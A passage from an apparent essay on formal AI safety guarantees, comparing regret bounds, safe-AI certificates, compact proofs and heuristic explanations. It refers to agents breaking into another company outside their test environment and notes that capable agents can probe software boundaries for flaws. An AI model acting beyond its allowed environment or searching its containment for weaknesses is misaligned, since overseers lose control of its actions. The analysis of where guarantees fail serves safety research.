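None of the four guarantees would have ruled out this break-in if it had relied on the same boundary. A certificate whose world model ended at the edge of the test environment would have been valid, but it would not have covered what the agents did outside. A regret bound would have applied to the agents' scores, and breaking into another company doesn't necessarily lower a score.

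A proof or estimate that covered only the evaluators' prepared inputs would not have applied to anything the agents read outside the test environment. If agents can also write to each other, the distribution of their inputs depends on their outputs, so no sample collected from isolated agents represents it. LawZero's theorem has a similar gap, because it covers a single predictor, and extending it to groups of interacting predictors remains future work.

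The safest boundary is one that holds whatever the agent does. If the waterworks installs a chlorine pump that can't deliver a dangerous dose even at full power, nobody has to prove anything about the network to rule out an overdose. However, the pump may be too weak when a flood washes sewage into the river, and the waterworks would still need to check the strength of each chlorine delivery.

Software boundaries are harder to secure because a capable agent can search them for flaws. Proofs of the software's correctness, like those ARIA now funds, would help, but they would rely on their own assumptions about the hardware and the people who run it.

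The table gives the condition under which each guarantee would rule out each failure.

| Failure | Regret bound | Guaranteed safe AI certificate | Compact proof | Heuristic explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misspecified objective | Advice or inferred preferences supply a reward that registers every serious harm | The written specification covers the harm | Somebody expresses the harm as a formal property of the network's outputs | The detector recognises the harm, and the model can't fool it |
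| Irreversible mistake while learning | An advisor who never enters a trap is available, and one trap would cost more reward than the bound allows | The world model, or a theory it still treats as plausible, includes the permanent damage, and a safe fallback exists | Somebody reruns the proof after every change of weights, and it covers every input and formally defines the damage | Somebody updates the explanation after every change of weights, and the detector recognises damage that appears only later |
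| Effects outside the modelled boundary | The class of environments includes the effect, and the reward registers it | The world model includes the effect, or something independent of the agent enforces the boundary | The proof covers every input, and the equipment that carries out the outputs behaves as assumed | The input distribution matches real use, including messages from other agents, and the detector takes the effect into account |
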